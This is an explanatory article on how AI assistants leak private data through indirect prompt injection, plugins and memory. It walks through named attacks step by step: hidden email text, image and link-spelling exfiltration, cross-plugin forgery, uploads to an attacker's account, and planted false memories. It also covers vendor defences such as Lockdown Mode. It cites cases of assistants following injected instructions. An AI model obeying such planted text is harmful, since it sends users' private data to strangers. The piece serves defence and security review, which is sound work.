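# How AI assistants leak private data through prompt injection, plugins and memory

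## Tracing how text an assistant reads can expose its user's data

An AI assistant writes its answers with a large language model (LLM), a program trained on text that produces each answer piece by piece from all the text it is given, called its context. The context holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any stored facts about the user and any documents the assistant has just fetched, such as emails or web pages, some of which strangers may have written. If a stranger's document contains an instruction and the model follows it, the assistant can end up sending the user's private data to that stranger. Security researchers call the planted instruction an indirect prompt injection and the sending exfiltration.

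Researchers demonstrated the problem in early 2023, and it persists. Faisal (2026) reported in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that the security group Cato AI Labs disclosed three flaws on December 3, 2026. Each could let an unopened email make Microsoft's office assistant leak confidential data. Microsoft has patched all three, and Cato knows of no affected customers.

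### One stream of text

A model on its own only produces text. To read a mailbox or open a web page, it needs tools, which are functions it can call. The developer lists the tools in the context, along with a format for using them. When the model writes a line in that format, ordinary software outside the model runs the function and pastes the result into the context, and the model continues writing. An agent is an assistant that chooses and makes several such calls in a row to finish a task. A plugin is a tool supplied by an outside company (called an "app" or "connector" in newer products).

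That pasting puts a fetched email in the same sequence of text as the user's request and the developer's rules. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes all of it as "glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes. Willison, a software developer who has collected dozens of examples of these leaks, coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022. He named it after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it.

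Prompt injection is only partly like SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the customer's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

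Developers tag each part of the context as coming from the system (the developer), the user, a tool or the model itself, and the model is supposed to give a tool's output less authority than a user's request. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether those labels hold inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which tag was in use. When they then tried text whose style and tag didn't match, text that read like a user's request but carried the tool tag still registered as user text at around 80 percent or higher in three of the models. A model can apparently mistake a command on a web page for the user's own if it is written like one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026)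 lists labels as useful engineering practice but does not count them as a hard security boundary.

Willison (2024) complained that people often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, in which users try to talk a model out of its own rules. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect injection, where the attacker may never touch the assistant. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the instruction to a third party, "not the user nor the AI". David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. In a security review, typing forbidden requests into the chat box tests for jailbreaks but reveals very little about what happens when the same words arrive in an email.

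### The 2023 demonstrations

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) is the founding work. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues dropped that assumption and built a mock chat assistant to test. They ran it on two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older text-davinci-003, and gave it tools to search the web, view the page the user had open, fetch a web address, read and send email, read an address book, and read from and write to a small memory. The tools returned content the researchers had prepared, and none touched a real system. The developer's instructions for the GPT-4 version told it to avoid prompt injections, but this did not help.

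The researchers also attacked a real product, Bing Chat, which Microsoft had just released and built on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open, so the researchers put their instructions in comments in the code of web pages. Browsers don't display such comments, but the model received them. The researchers stored the pages on their own computers, so the public could not come across them. Bing Chat ended a conversation when a user typed a known jailbreak, but not when the same sort of text came from a web page.

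Greshake and colleagues showed in a Bing Chat session how injected text could make an assistant leak a user's name without access to files or email. The text instructed the model to find out the user's real name, put it into a web address and present that address as an innocent link. One of the researchers played the user and asked about tomorrow's weather. The assistant answered, then asked about the user's plans for the next day, and then about their work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked what topics they covered and whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive website with a personal "code", which was the name spelled roughly backwards at the end of the address. The injection specified the goal and the form of the link, and the model generated the small talk itself. The researchers had in mind a government trying to identify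 reporters or whistle-blowers. However, the theft depended on the user giving a name and clicking the link, and the researcher playing the user was cooperating.

The email demonstration needed less from the user, who only asked the mock assistant to check for new messages. One message contained instructions to send a copy of itself to every contact. The assistant fetched the message, looked up the address book and composed the same email to all three people in it. Any assistant that read those copies could do the same, which makes the email a worm, a program that spreads itself. The assistant reported that it had followed the email's instructions, so the attack was not stealthy.

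For the memory test, the researchers had an already hijacked assistant save part of the injected text as its note on the last conversation. They then deleted the session, which removed the attacker's text from the context but left the saved copy in storage, and started a new one. The new assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, and then it followed the injected instruction again. The instruction was only to talk like a pirate, but it could have been anything.

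Not everything worked so well. Injections aimed at GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, lost much of their effect inside larger projects.

These demonstrations show that the attacks were feasible, but not how often they would succeed. Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates; they considered doing so in open-ended conversations a separate research problem. They did report that their injections often worked on the first draft, even with spelling mistakes. The mock assistant may also have been an easy target. In the GPT-4 version, the researchers passed fetched emails to the model under the system label, which carries the most authority, whereas a current product would use the tool label. They also had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, the products closest to the mock-up.

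The 2023 results are now mainly of historical interest, though the attack still takes the same basic form. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), models have become harder to fool with blunt commands, and attackers have turned to deceptive messages that seem plausible, such as a follow-up from a colleague about staff records. Some recent assistants resist these attacks well. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) counted more than 6,000 hostile emails and no leaked secrets. But real attackers have adopted the method. In *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, Mascellino (2026) reported phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's assistant.

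### Three conditions for a theft

Willison reduced that shape to three conditions, which he calls the "lethal trifecta":

- The assistant has access to private data.
- Text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
- The assistant has some way to communicate outward that could carry the data.

An assistant that meets all three conditions is vulnerable to data theft. Here is how a theft might happen with an assistant that can read the user's mail and fetch web pages.

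1. The attacker emails the user about a delivery. Under the visible text sits a passage in white letters on a white background. The user sees nothing odd, but the email tool hands over the text whatever its colour.
2. The user asks for a summary of the message. The model calls the email tool, and the software pastes the whole message into the context, hidden passage included.
3. The passage reads like part of the job. It asks for the contents of another message, say the latest one from the user's bank, and the model calls the email tool again. The mail server has no reason to object, since the user's own assistant is reading the user's own mail.
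4. The passage also asks the model to look up a page on the attacker's site, with the text of the bank's message added to the end of the address. The model calls the page-fetching tool.
5. The attacker's server records every address that anyone requests from it, so the bank's message arrives with the request. It makes no difference what page comes back.
6. The model writes the summary, and the user reads about a delivery.

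The assistant had permission to make each call. David C describes this as a confused deputy problem, in which a component with high privileges uses them on behalf of someone who has none. In some products, step 4 does not need a page-fetching tool, because the chat window itself requests an image from an address the model has written.

The theft fails if any one condition is missing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes nearly the same case, in which a spam email tells an assistant to collect the contents of the user's inbox and forward them. If the assistant processes only mail from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches the model. If it has no access to private data, the model may follow the instruction but has no private data to send. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the model may collect the data but cannot deliver it. The rule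 allows an assistant at most two of these three properties within a session unless a human supervises it.

The 2023 demonstrations show why each cut is harder to make than it sounds. The self-spreading email would reach its second victim from a friend's address, so a list of trusted senders would let it in. The journalist's assistant had no private files to read, but the conversation itself contained private data. Counting by session can miss a planted memory, because text that a stranger wrote on Monday can still be in the context on Thursday, even if no stranger's email is. Human approval may also fail, because people may confirm a warning without reading it, as Meta concedes.

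Willison thinks the outward route is by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the assistant much less useful. That seems right for an email assistant, which is of little use if it cannot read mail from strangers and useless if it cannot read the user's mail at all. Cutting off the outward route does not stop the model from following the hidden text, so it may still write a false summary, but it cannot send out the bank's message.

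### An inventory for the reviewer

Someone assessing a particular assistant can make a table with a column for each of the three conditions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) includes similar questions about what data the agent can access, which low-trust inputs can influence it and which outside destinations it can reach. The inventory for an imagined assistant with mail, web pages, shared files and a memory might look like this.

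| Part of the assistant | Private data it can read | Who else can write to it | Where it can send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Every message | Anyone who knows the address | Any email address |
| Page fetching | None | The page's owner, and anyone who can post there | Any web address, with data written into it |
| Shared files | Every document the user can open | Anyone who can edit a file or share one with the user | Nowhere (read-only) |
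| Memory | Facts kept from past chats | No outsider directly, but the model may save text it has read | Nowhere |
| Chat window | The current conversation | Whoever wrote the text that the user pastes in | Links and pictures in the answer |

Once an outsider's text is in the context, it can cause the assistant to use any of its tools, so every entry in the "who else" column has to be combined with every kind of private data and every destination. The table has five ways in, four stores of private data and three ways out, which makes 60 possible leaks. Stopping the page-fetching tool from opening arbitrary addresses removes 20 of them. Cutting off the mailbox as a store of data removes 15 but inconveniences the user far more.

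Two of the columns are easy to fill in wrongly. The last column should not say "nowhere" for page fetching, even though fetching looks like reading. Greshake and colleagues noted that a read operation can carry data out because the request itself reaches the attacker. For a mailbox, the "who else" column should name the people who write the incoming mail, not the account's owner. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) sets two requirements for a successful injection: the attacker controls some outside data, and the instruction survives whatever processing the application does before the model sees it. A row can therefore come off the list if the software passes on only a date or a number from it, but should stay on if the software passes on free text.

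Listing each capability separately also helps, because a single product can fill all three columns, and a reviewer who simply marked it as trusted would miss how an attacker could combine them. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read public bug reports, which anyone can file, read the user's private code, and publish proposed changes where an attacker would see them.

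The last step is to check the safeguard meant to stop data from leaving by each path. OpenAI warns that requiring approval before a message is sent does not prevent disclosure through another permitted path. In the table above, requiring confirmation for outgoing email would leave the page-fetching tool and the chat window available, and the delivery email would still cause the bank's message to leak.

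## Blocking the routes by which data leaves

The chat window can leak data because ChatGPT and many other assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. To display a Markdown image, the chat window requests a web address that the model wrote, and that address can contain private data.

### Pictures that carry text out

Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, found in late March 2023 that an attacker could use these images to steal a ChatGPT conversation. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red, ran into the same flaw a few days later. SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server* credits them with independent discoveries. The leak works like this:

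1. Injected text asks the model to add an image to its answer. It supplies an address on the attacker's server, with a blank at the end.
2. The model fills the blank with something from the conversation, such as the user's last message, and encodes the spaces and punctuation so that the address is valid.
3. The chat window recognises the line as an image, and the user's browser requests the address to get the picture.
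4. The attacker's server records the address, private text included, and sends back a picture.

Requiring the user's approval for tool calls would not block leaks through images, because the model calls no tool. In *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, Samoilenko used a transparent image one pixel wide, which a user would be unlikely to notice. A script on a web page added his instructions to any text a visitor copied, and the visitor then pasted them into ChatGPT. In one test, ChatGPT had just corrected some code containing a password, and all of the code reached his server. In another, ChatGPT added an image to every later answer, and each image carried the user's latest message.

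The attack was unreliable because ChatGPT's response to the same instructions varies from one attempt to the next. Samoilenko also found it easy to extract earlier messages or code, but very difficult to get ChatGPT to pick out passwords.

Plugins removed the need for the victim to paste anything. In Rehberger's *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), the instructions sat on a web page that ChatGPT read through a browsing plugin. He reported the image flaw to OpenAI on April 9, 2023, and OpenAI eventually told him that it considered this a feature and planned no changes. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same flaw. According to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a comment or an advertisement on a page could be used to steal other data from that page. In the demonstration, the injected text made Bing Chat wait two turns before writing the image, so the leak didn't coincide with anything suspicious.

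### One plugin calling another

An attacker could also use the same browsing plugin to reach data outside the conversation. Rehberger first noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin without the user asking. He then looked for a plugin with broader permissions and found Zapier's, which could read a user's email, files and Slack messages once the user had granted it access.

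Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes an attack that starts when the victim asks ChatGPT to read a page. The page contains instructions to fetch the latest email through Zapier, summarise it in 20 words, add the summary to an address on the attacker's server and open that address with the browsing plugin. Zapier receives an authorised request, so ChatGPT is again a confused deputy. Rehberger called this cross-plugin request forgery, after an older web attack in which a hostile page makes the visitor's browser send commands to another site.

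Zapier responded by requiring the user to confirm the action in a way that Zapier could authenticate. Authentication is essential because, if confirming only meant opening a link in the chat, the attacker could tell ChatGPT to open it. The user has to give approval through something the model does not control.

Such a confirmation protects the mailbox but interrupts users whenever they want ChatGPT to read mail. It doesn't stop the image leak, and it depends on users knowing what they are approving. Rehberger wanted ChatGPT to show which plugin it was about to call and what data it would send, and perhaps let the user edit the data first. He also thought that one plugin should not be able to invoke another by default. That restriction would have stopped both the flight search and the email theft, but it would also hinder legitimate tasks that need two plugins, such as reading a hotel's page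 and then putting the dates in a calendar.

### Checking the address before loading it

Microsoft was the first of the two companies to fix the image leak. It added a content security policy to Bing Chat, which is a list that a website sends to the browser of the places from which it may load images and other material. The browser refuses to load anything from elsewhere, even if an injected prompt makes the model include it in a reply. In his original post, Rehberger dated the fix to June 15, 2023, the day Microsoft notified him, but in a later post he dated it to May 2023. When he tested the fix, his earlier attacks no longer worked, and the policy allowed images from only four Bing domains. Bing Chat could still show images it had generated, but not images from arbitrary websites.

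OpenAI did not release a fix until December 2023, and its fix was less strict. The day before its release, Rehberger had stolen a conversation from a consenting participant in a live demonstration. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* explains that the ChatGPT web app now sent each image's address to an OpenAI service called url_safe and loaded the image only if the service approved the address. Users could still see images from many outside sites, so they lost fewer images than Bing Chat's users did. But OpenAI did not publish the criteria, and the service sometimes approved addresses on Rehberger's server. He tried 36 of them, one for each letter and digit, and nine passed. With these he could send the word "hi", one letter per image.

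The web app itself triggered the check, so every other app needed its own version. The iPhone app had none at the time, and Rehberger later found it missing from the Mac app too. He recommended running the check on OpenAI's servers, where it would cover all the apps. Reviewers should therefore repeat the image test in each app, since an assistant that passes in the browser may still fail on the phone.

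### The public-address rule

By 2025 ChatGPT could also open web pages from OpenAI's own servers, where no browser policy applies. Researchers at the security company Radware used this in an attack they called ShadowLeak. An email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent add private data from a Gmail inbox to a web address and open it. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI then prohibited ChatGPT from adding to web addresses or altering them in any other way before opening them.

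OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (January 2026) describes a more general rule. ChatGPT may fetch a web address automatically only if OpenAI's crawler has already seen that exact address. The crawler records public addresses in its index and has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address that the model has just made up to hold the user's bank balance will not be there. If there is no match, the system either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. The warning can show what information the request would transmit.

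OpenAI had considered a list of trusted sites, but many reputable sites offer redirects to other addresses, which an attacker could use to get from a trusted site to their own. A short list would also produce frequent warnings, which people learn to click through. The public-address rule keeps most of the web available, so it restricts users much less than a block on outside images. It still causes some inconvenience, because it treats a harmless page that the crawler hasn't reached the same way as a malicious one.

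The guarantee covers only private data inside the address, but a request also reveals other things. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT was still loading images from pages it had summarised, which revealed the user's IP address and browser to the image's owner. Rehberger warned in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that a developer at OpenAI who doesn't know about the check may build a feature without it. That worry seems reasonable given what happened with the phone and Mac apps.

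### Spelling with approved addresses

The rule also has a gap that careful engineering can't fully close. It stops the model from writing a new address, but the model still chooses which existing addresses to open, and that choice carries information.

Suppose an attacker has a website with 36 public pages, and the crawler has recorded all of them. The injected text assigns one page to each letter and digit. To send a name, the model opens the pages in the order that spells it, and the attacker reads the name from the server's log. Each request selects one of 36 pages and so carries log₂(36), or about 5.2 bits. A ten-character name takes ten requests. If the attacker instead has a page for every pair of characters, or 36 × 36 = 1,296 pages, each request carries about 10.3 bits and the same name takes five requests. In general, one request to any of *N* approved addresses can carry up to log₂(*N*)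 bits.

An attacker can still spell out any text when most of the addresses are blocked. The nine that passed Rehberger's test in 2023 are enough, because two requests in a row can have 81 different outcomes and the attacker needs only 36 characters. Blocking three-quarters of the addresses therefore only doubles the number of requests. An attacker doesn't always need to spell, either. If a thousand pages each stood for a common surname, one request would send the name. Two pages are enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the inbox contains a message from a cancer clinic.

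Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, got around the ban on altering addresses with an attack called *ZombieAgent*. He sent an email containing a ready-made address for each letter, digit and space. When the user later asked ChatGPT to do anything with Gmail, it read the inbox, including this email, found the sensitive information and opened the address for each character in turn. It opened them from OpenAI's servers, before the user saw any answer. This is called a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual.

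Requests can arrive out of order, so Babo added numbered versions of every address, one for each position in the text. Ten positions and 36 characters require 360 addresses. He also showed that the attack could spread by having ChatGPT send email addresses from the inbox to the attacker's server, which then mailed the same instructions to each of them. In the 2023 worm, the assistant sent the copies itself, so removing its permission to send email would have stopped that worm but not this one. Babo reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and three days later submitted an improved version of the attack that he said worked every time. OpenAI fixed the flaw on December 16.

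GitHub had faced the same trick a few months earlier. Its coding assistant, Copilot Chat, loaded outside images only through a GitHub service that required a valid signature in each address, and an attacker could not produce new signatures during a chat. Legit Security's *CamoLeak* describes how to get around this by preparing a signed address for every character in advance and having Copilot spell out the stolen text as a row of images. Petri's *GitHub Copilot Chat Hit by ‘CamoLeak’ Flaw Allowing Silent Data Exfiltration* reports that GitHub disabled images in Copilot Chat entirely on August 14, 2025. The fix was blunt, but a programming assistant can probably do without images more easily than a general one can. Willison describes a theft from Claude's memory that also took the data letter by letter, through links on a fetched page.

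The public-address rule would have stopped ZombieAgent only if the attacker's pages were missing from the index, and a patient attacker can publish pages and wait for the crawler to index them. Rehberger points out that anyone with a fairly large blog probably has 36 indexed addresses already, and he notes that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the problem.

He suggests two related limits. ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it, or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would garble a message that repeats a letter. If the model tried to spell "hannah" with 36 addresses, the server would receive only H, A and N. Users would hardly notice, except those who need a page to refresh. But the limits do little against numbered addresses like Babo's, which are never used twice. An attacker would have to get 360 pages into the index instead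 of 36, which takes more work but doesn't prevent the attack.

A cap on the total number of requests would be harder to evade. In 2023 Rehberger proposed allowing only one image per answer, or a handful at most. With a cap of three images and 1,296 addresses to choose from, an attacker gets six characters per answer. The cap would rarely affect people in a chat, who seldom need more than a few images, but it would severely limit a research agent, which has to open dozens of pages.

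### An approved site that accepts uploads

Letter-by-letter leaks are slow because the attacker learns only which address the assistant opened. But if an approved site accepts uploads, the assistant can send whole files.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access. In October 2025, the default setting allowed connections only to a short allowlist of sites, mostly software download sites for programmers. Rehberger noticed that the first entry was Anthropic's own programming interface (API). Its Files API lets customers upload files to their accounts, and the key sent with an upload determines which account receives the files.

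Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrates an attack that uses this. A user asks Claude to analyse a document from the attacker. Instructions in the document make Claude save the user's last conversation to a file in the sandbox, then run code that uploads the file to the attacker's account with the attacker's key. The network filter allows the upload because it goes to Anthropic. Each file could be up to 30 megabytes, or about 30 million characters of plain text, which would take 30 million requests to send at one character per request.

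The attack worked on the first try but then failed for a long while, because Claude treated a key visible in the instructions as suspicious, and Rehberger had to disguise his purpose better. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, and said five days later that this had been a mistake. Its documentation advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected with their data, which is a lot to ask of people who use an assistant to save time.

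In January 2026 PromptArmor, a security company, demonstrated the same route in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product that works with folders on the user's computer. The demonstration used a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic then added a filter inside Cowork's isolated environment that accepts only the access token issued for that session. An upload with anyone else's key now fails. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October, in which the sandbox could communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

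This repair offers the best trade-off of those described here, because Claude can still reach Anthropic's interface and hardly any user has a reason to upload files to a stranger's account. But it works for only one site, and only because Anthropic runs both ends of the connection. Rehberger thought that other sites on the default list might allow similar thefts. The list included GitHub, where anyone can open an account and store files. InfoQ concludes that approving a domain grants access to every function reachable through it. Reviewers should therefore check whether each approved site accepts data, and into whose account.

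### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest fix is to stop making live requests. It introduced Lockdown Mode for business and institutional customers in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in this mode ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, and that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. This prevents attackers from using the order of page requests to spell out private data, at least for browsing. The model may still open 36 pages in a revealing order, but it opens OpenAI's copies, so the attacker's server receives no requests to log.

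Willison (2026) approved of Lockdown Mode, mainly because its restrictions are fixed rules and do not rely on another AI model that an attacker could also fool. He also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect data from a determined attacker.

The price is high. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what users lose:

- live web pages, so search results may be out of date or missing
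- pictures from the web, and possibly all pictures in ordinary answers (image generation still works)
- Deep Research and agent mode
- file downloads for data analysis, although users can still upload files themselves
- network access for code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing workspace

On personal accounts it also blocks live access to connected services and any actions in them that conflict with its protections. Someone who bought an assistant to book travel or research a market would get little use from it in this mode. OpenAI says that most users do not need the mode and recommends it for people such as executives and security teams. Users can switch it off for a single chat, which is more convenient, but they must then recognise the risky chats in advance.

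Lockdown Mode does not change memory, file uploads or conversation sharing, and it does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In company accounts, apps are the largest route by which data can leave, and administrators decide which ones remain available. OpenAI advises them to judge each action by who could see its result. Reading from a trusted app is relatively unlikely to leak data, although it may give the assistant the data an attacker wants. Writing is more dangerous because an assistant can publish a secret through a trusted app, as with the GitHub connector. OpenAI recommends enabling write actions only when administrators are confident that only trusted people will see the result.

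OpenAI does not promise that Lockdown Mode will prevent every leak, and it lists unforeseen combinations of features among the remaining risks. The security company Check Point found a way to bypass the mode, and OpenAI patched the bypass on September 18, 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

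## Protecting what the assistant remembers

Lockdown Mode leaves memory switched on. An assistant with memory stores private data even if the user has never connected a mailbox or a file, and it can carry a stranger's text from one conversation into the next. An attacker can therefore use hostile content to extract private data from memory or to write to it.

### How ChatGPT and Claude remember

Both assistants have used three mechanisms:

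- Saved facts are short entries, such as "User lives in London", that the model writes with a tool during a chat.
- Summaries condense many past chats, and the software adds them to the context of new ones.
- Search over old chats brings in passages only when the model looks for them.

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a set of saved facts. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that ChatGPT relied on strong cues to save them, such as a request to remember a trip, and that they tended to become outdated. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that learns from the chat history, and in 2026 it rebuilt memory around that process. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, memory can also draw on stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, so its sources may include text written by strangers.

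Claude used to summarise the user's chats once a day and add the summary to each new conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes how the company replaced this in 2026 with short topic files that Claude saves during the chat. The files exclude sensitive topics such as health and religion unless the user opts in. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* notes that these searches appear in the conversation as tool calls. Claude needs no such call to read a summary already in the context, so an attacker can use injected text to request its contents immediately.

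*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about real people. Eighty users obtained copies of their data under European privacy law and donated them. Sixty-five had saved memories, 2,050 in all. ChatGPT had created 96 percent of these without any request that the researchers could detect. Twenty-eight percent contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52 percent contained psychological insights, mostly about what the person wanted. One recorded a fear of failure in career decisions. About a third of the participants had health information in memory.

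These were fairly heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each. The researchers searched for requests by keyword, so they may have missed some. GPT-4o did most of the labelling. Its labels matched those of human annotators 93 percent of the time for psychological content but only 74 percent for personal data, so the 28 percent figure is the less reliable of the two.

The memories were also mostly accurate. Dash and colleagues count 84 percent as directly grounded in what the user had written, which makes them useful both for personalisation and to anyone who steals them. Some of the rest may have come from uploaded files. That is harmless if the file is the user's own CV, but an attacker could use the same route to plant a memory.

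### Reading memory out

Ayush Paul (2026), in *The Memory Heist*, set out to steal memories using only Claude's everyday chat and its built-in web tools. Anthropic had anticipated the obvious theft, in which the model adds private data to the end of an address. Claude's page-fetching tool would open an address only if it met one of three conditions:

- The user had typed it.
- A web search had returned it.
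- A page that Claude had already fetched linked to it.

When Paul asked Claude to put his name into an address, the request failed. But the last condition let the owner of a page decide which addresses Claude could open next. Paul built a site whose home page linked to one page for each letter. Each of those pages linked to another full set, which his server generated on demand. Claude could now spell a name by following links, from /a to /ay to /ayu, without composing an address. Each address contained everything spelled so far, so the final request alone delivered the whole text, and Paul didn't need the numbered pages that the ZombieAgent attack had used to keep its letters in order.

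Paul still had to get Claude to do it. Simple injections were unreliable, and Claude treated a fake loyalty scheme as suspicious. He succeeded with a coffee shop's website behind a page that imitated the bot check used by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. The page said that AI assistants could now enter by identifying their user, and that this required browsing to the user's profile letter by letter. Willison (2026) adds in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that the site showed this page only to Claude, which made it harder for a person to spot. The attack obtained Paul's name, home city and employer.

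Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally. It removed Claude's ability to follow links found in fetched pages. This hinders research tasks, where one page often leads to the next, but it works even when the cover story is convincing. Claude can still open addresses from search results, which leaves a gap like the one in OpenAI's public-address rule.

The fix did not change the memories themselves, and anything else that gets into a chat can still reach them. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes an attack that began with a search advertisement showing a genuine claude.com address. Clicking the advertisement redirected the victim to an address containing the injection, which could make Claude summarise past conversations into a profile of the user. The attack did not require the victim to have connected any services.

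### Planting a memory

An attacker who can write to memory needs the victim to read a hostile page only once. Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a mock assistant would reload an injected instruction from its own notes. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes how Rehberger did this to ChatGPT's Mac app in 2024 and turned it into continuing theft:

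1. The user asks ChatGPT to read a web page or document that contains the attacker's instructions.
2. The instructions make ChatGPT call its memory tool and save an entry. The entry directs ChatGPT to put an image in every future answer, with the conversation's text in the image's address.
3. The user closes the chat. The page is no longer in the context, but the entry is still in memory.
4. The user starts a new chat about something else. ChatGPT loads the entry and writes the image, and the app requests it from the attacker's server.
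5. The same thing happens with each later message and reply, in that chat and the ones after it.

The image can be invisible. Rehberger pointed out that the stored entry could, in principle, also make ChatGPT fetch new instructions from the attacker, who could then change the attack without a second injection.

OpenAI had known about the image leak since April 2023, but its url_safe check did not cover the Mac app. Rehberger's reports about memory followed in 2024:

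- **May 2024:** He reports that a web page can plant false memories. OpenAI closes the report as a model safety issue.
- **June 2024:** He sends OpenAI a demonstration of the complete attack, in which the theft continues across chats.
- **September 2024:** OpenAI fixes the Mac app in version 1.2024.247, and Rehberger presents the attack on September 20.

The September fix stopped data from leaking through images, but web pages and documents could still write to memory, as Rehberger stressed at the time. Presumably, entries planted before the update also remained and could be used to leak data again if someone found another way to send it out.

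Tenable, a security company, found one. By then ChatGPT had a partial defence. A separate model, SearchGPT, read web pages for it and could not see the user's memories. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) describes how a blog comment can get past this by making SearchGPT end its summary with further instructions. ChatGPT reads the summary as part of the conversation, follows the instructions and saves a memory that the user wants every response to include private information. The data then leaves one letter at a time, through Bing links that url_safe approves. Isolating SearchGPT failed because ChatGPT still received its output as free text.

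Tenable also found that ChatGPT received its memories along with the developer's instructions, so a sentence from a stranger's blog comment could end up beside the text with the most authority in the context. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o, but confirmed that several of its other attacks still worked on GPT-5. Tenable's earlier advisory, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, records that Tenable sent OpenAI a full report on December 30, 2024, and then asked six times for a status update. It lists the flaw as unpatched. By November 2025, Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws it had found.

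### False memories in newer models

Newer models are harder to fool, but they can still store what a stranger tells them. Embrace The Red's *Breaking Opus 4.7 with ChatGPT (Hacking Claude's Memory)* reports a test from April 2026. Rehberger had ChatGPT draw an image containing a puzzle whose solution was a fact about the user. He gave the image to Claude Opus 4.7 in a fresh account and asked the model only to analyze it. Claude solved the puzzle and saved four entries saying that the user was called Neo, was 43, worked as an astronaut at NASA, and liked ice cream and cookies.

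He ran the test ten times. In every run, Claude's reasoning showed that it had either identified a possible injection or questioned whether the memories were appropriate, but it still stored the false information in five of them.

This test produced false memories, but no data left the account. Ten trials are also too few to estimate the true success rate precisely. Five successes in ten give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 76 percent (by Wilson's method), and that range applies to only one image. Anthropic has since changed how Claude's memory works, so the measured rate may not apply to the current product.

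In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample of 700 pairs, each combining a document with a false memory to plant. They used one model to refine the attack's wording until it worked across many documents. When the assistant managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 percent of the false memories about preferences, beliefs and similar matters, and 91.5 percent of those meant to influence its later actions. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 64.2 and 6.5 percent. They also planted memories in the live ChatGPT and Claude websites in 24 of 25 attempts each. However, they chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so this isn't a general success rate.

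A planted memory then has to affect a later chat. The six models acted on the memory in 60 to 89 percent of the agent tasks when it was in the context and related to the new task. On unrelated tasks this fell to between 6 and 17 percent. Memories designed for data theft were also among the harder ones to plant. A leak in every chat, as in SpAIware, is therefore probably harder to achieve than a biased answer on a topic the attacker chose.

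### Security flaw or safety issue

Like OpenAI two years earlier, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report of planted memories as a safety issue rather than a security flaw. It encouraged him to write to a separate address for model problems, but he never got a reply. The label matters because companies usually patch security flaws and disclose them publicly.

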